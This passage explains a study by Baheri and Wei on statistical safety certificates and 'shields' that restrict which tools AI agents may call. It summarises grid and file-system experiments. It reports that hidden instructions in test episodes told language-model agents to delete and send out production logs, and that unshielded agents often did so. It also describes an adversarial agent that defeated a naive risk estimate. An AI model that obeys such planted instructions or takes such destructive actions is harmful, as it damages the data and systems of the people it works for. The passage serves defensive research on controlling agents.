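A safe stopping state limits how long the error can accumulate. If the operators can stop the system after $T$ steps and no loss can happen afterwards, they need a bound for only $T$ steps. Switching off the agent is not enough for a treated valve, so the system has to stop in a state where the option stays open without the agent's help.

### A certificate for tool-using agents

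In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei applied these ideas to agents that use language models to choose software tools. They replaced the agent's whole transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. In their file-system test, these were whether the agent was in a protected directory, could write files, had confirmation for a change, and had already issued a destructive command. A filter they call a shield lists the permitted tools for each combination of facts.

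The certificate depends on four assumptions:

- The next combination of facts depends only on the present combination and the chosen action.
- Harm is permanent.
- A HALT action, which hands control to a human, always leads to a safe final state.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent acts.

The engineer must also list every possible successor of each action. The agent's earlier choices affect which situations appear in the logs, so the method fixes in advance how many observations of each state and action it will use. If the logs contain too few observations of a state and action, the method allows any distribution over the listed successors. The resulting bound holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every agent that uses only permitted actions.

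Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a horizon of 16 steps, where they could calculate the true risk. Without a shield, the worst possible agent was almost certain to reach the dangerous area. With a shield built from 12,000 logged episodes, the certificate bounded the risk at 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They then repeated this with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

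In the file-system test, the horizon was 10 tool calls and the logs contained no examples of the harmful sequences. A method that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave these sequences zero probability and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The worst-case method blocked the adversary while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

They also ran a scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 language models for 150 episodes each. Some episodes contained hidden instructions to delete and send out production logs. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. For each agent, this result alone limits the unsafe rate to at most 2% per episode with 95% confidence. At a 2% rate, an agent would still have a 95% chance of at least one unsafe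 outcome in the next 150 episodes. The certificate's bound also covers untested agents, but only if its assumptions hold. The language models could reply only with the name of a tool, so the experiment did not test whether a more capable agent with more freedom could cause an effect missing from the list.

Because the horizon is short, a command whose damage appears after the tenth call counts as harm only if the engineer has classed the state it produces as unsafe. Risk also accumulates over repeated tasks. If each task carried the full 7.2% risk allowed by the grid certificate, the chance of at least one unsafe outcome in ten tasks would be 53%.

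Some violations of the assumptions only weaken the bound. If the past changes the next-state probabilities by at most $\eta$, measured as a sum of absolute differences, the certified risk over $T$ calls rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.02$, that is 10 percentage points over 10 calls and 100 over 100 calls. But if the model omits a possible next state, the guarantee no longer holds, even for a short task.

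Baheri and Wei ran a statistical test for effects of the past in their logs. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected such effects in four of the seven state–action pairs with enough data. It detected none with the full list of facts, but they cautioned that this does not prove the list complete, because the test covers only situations in the logs and one simple kind of dependence on the past.
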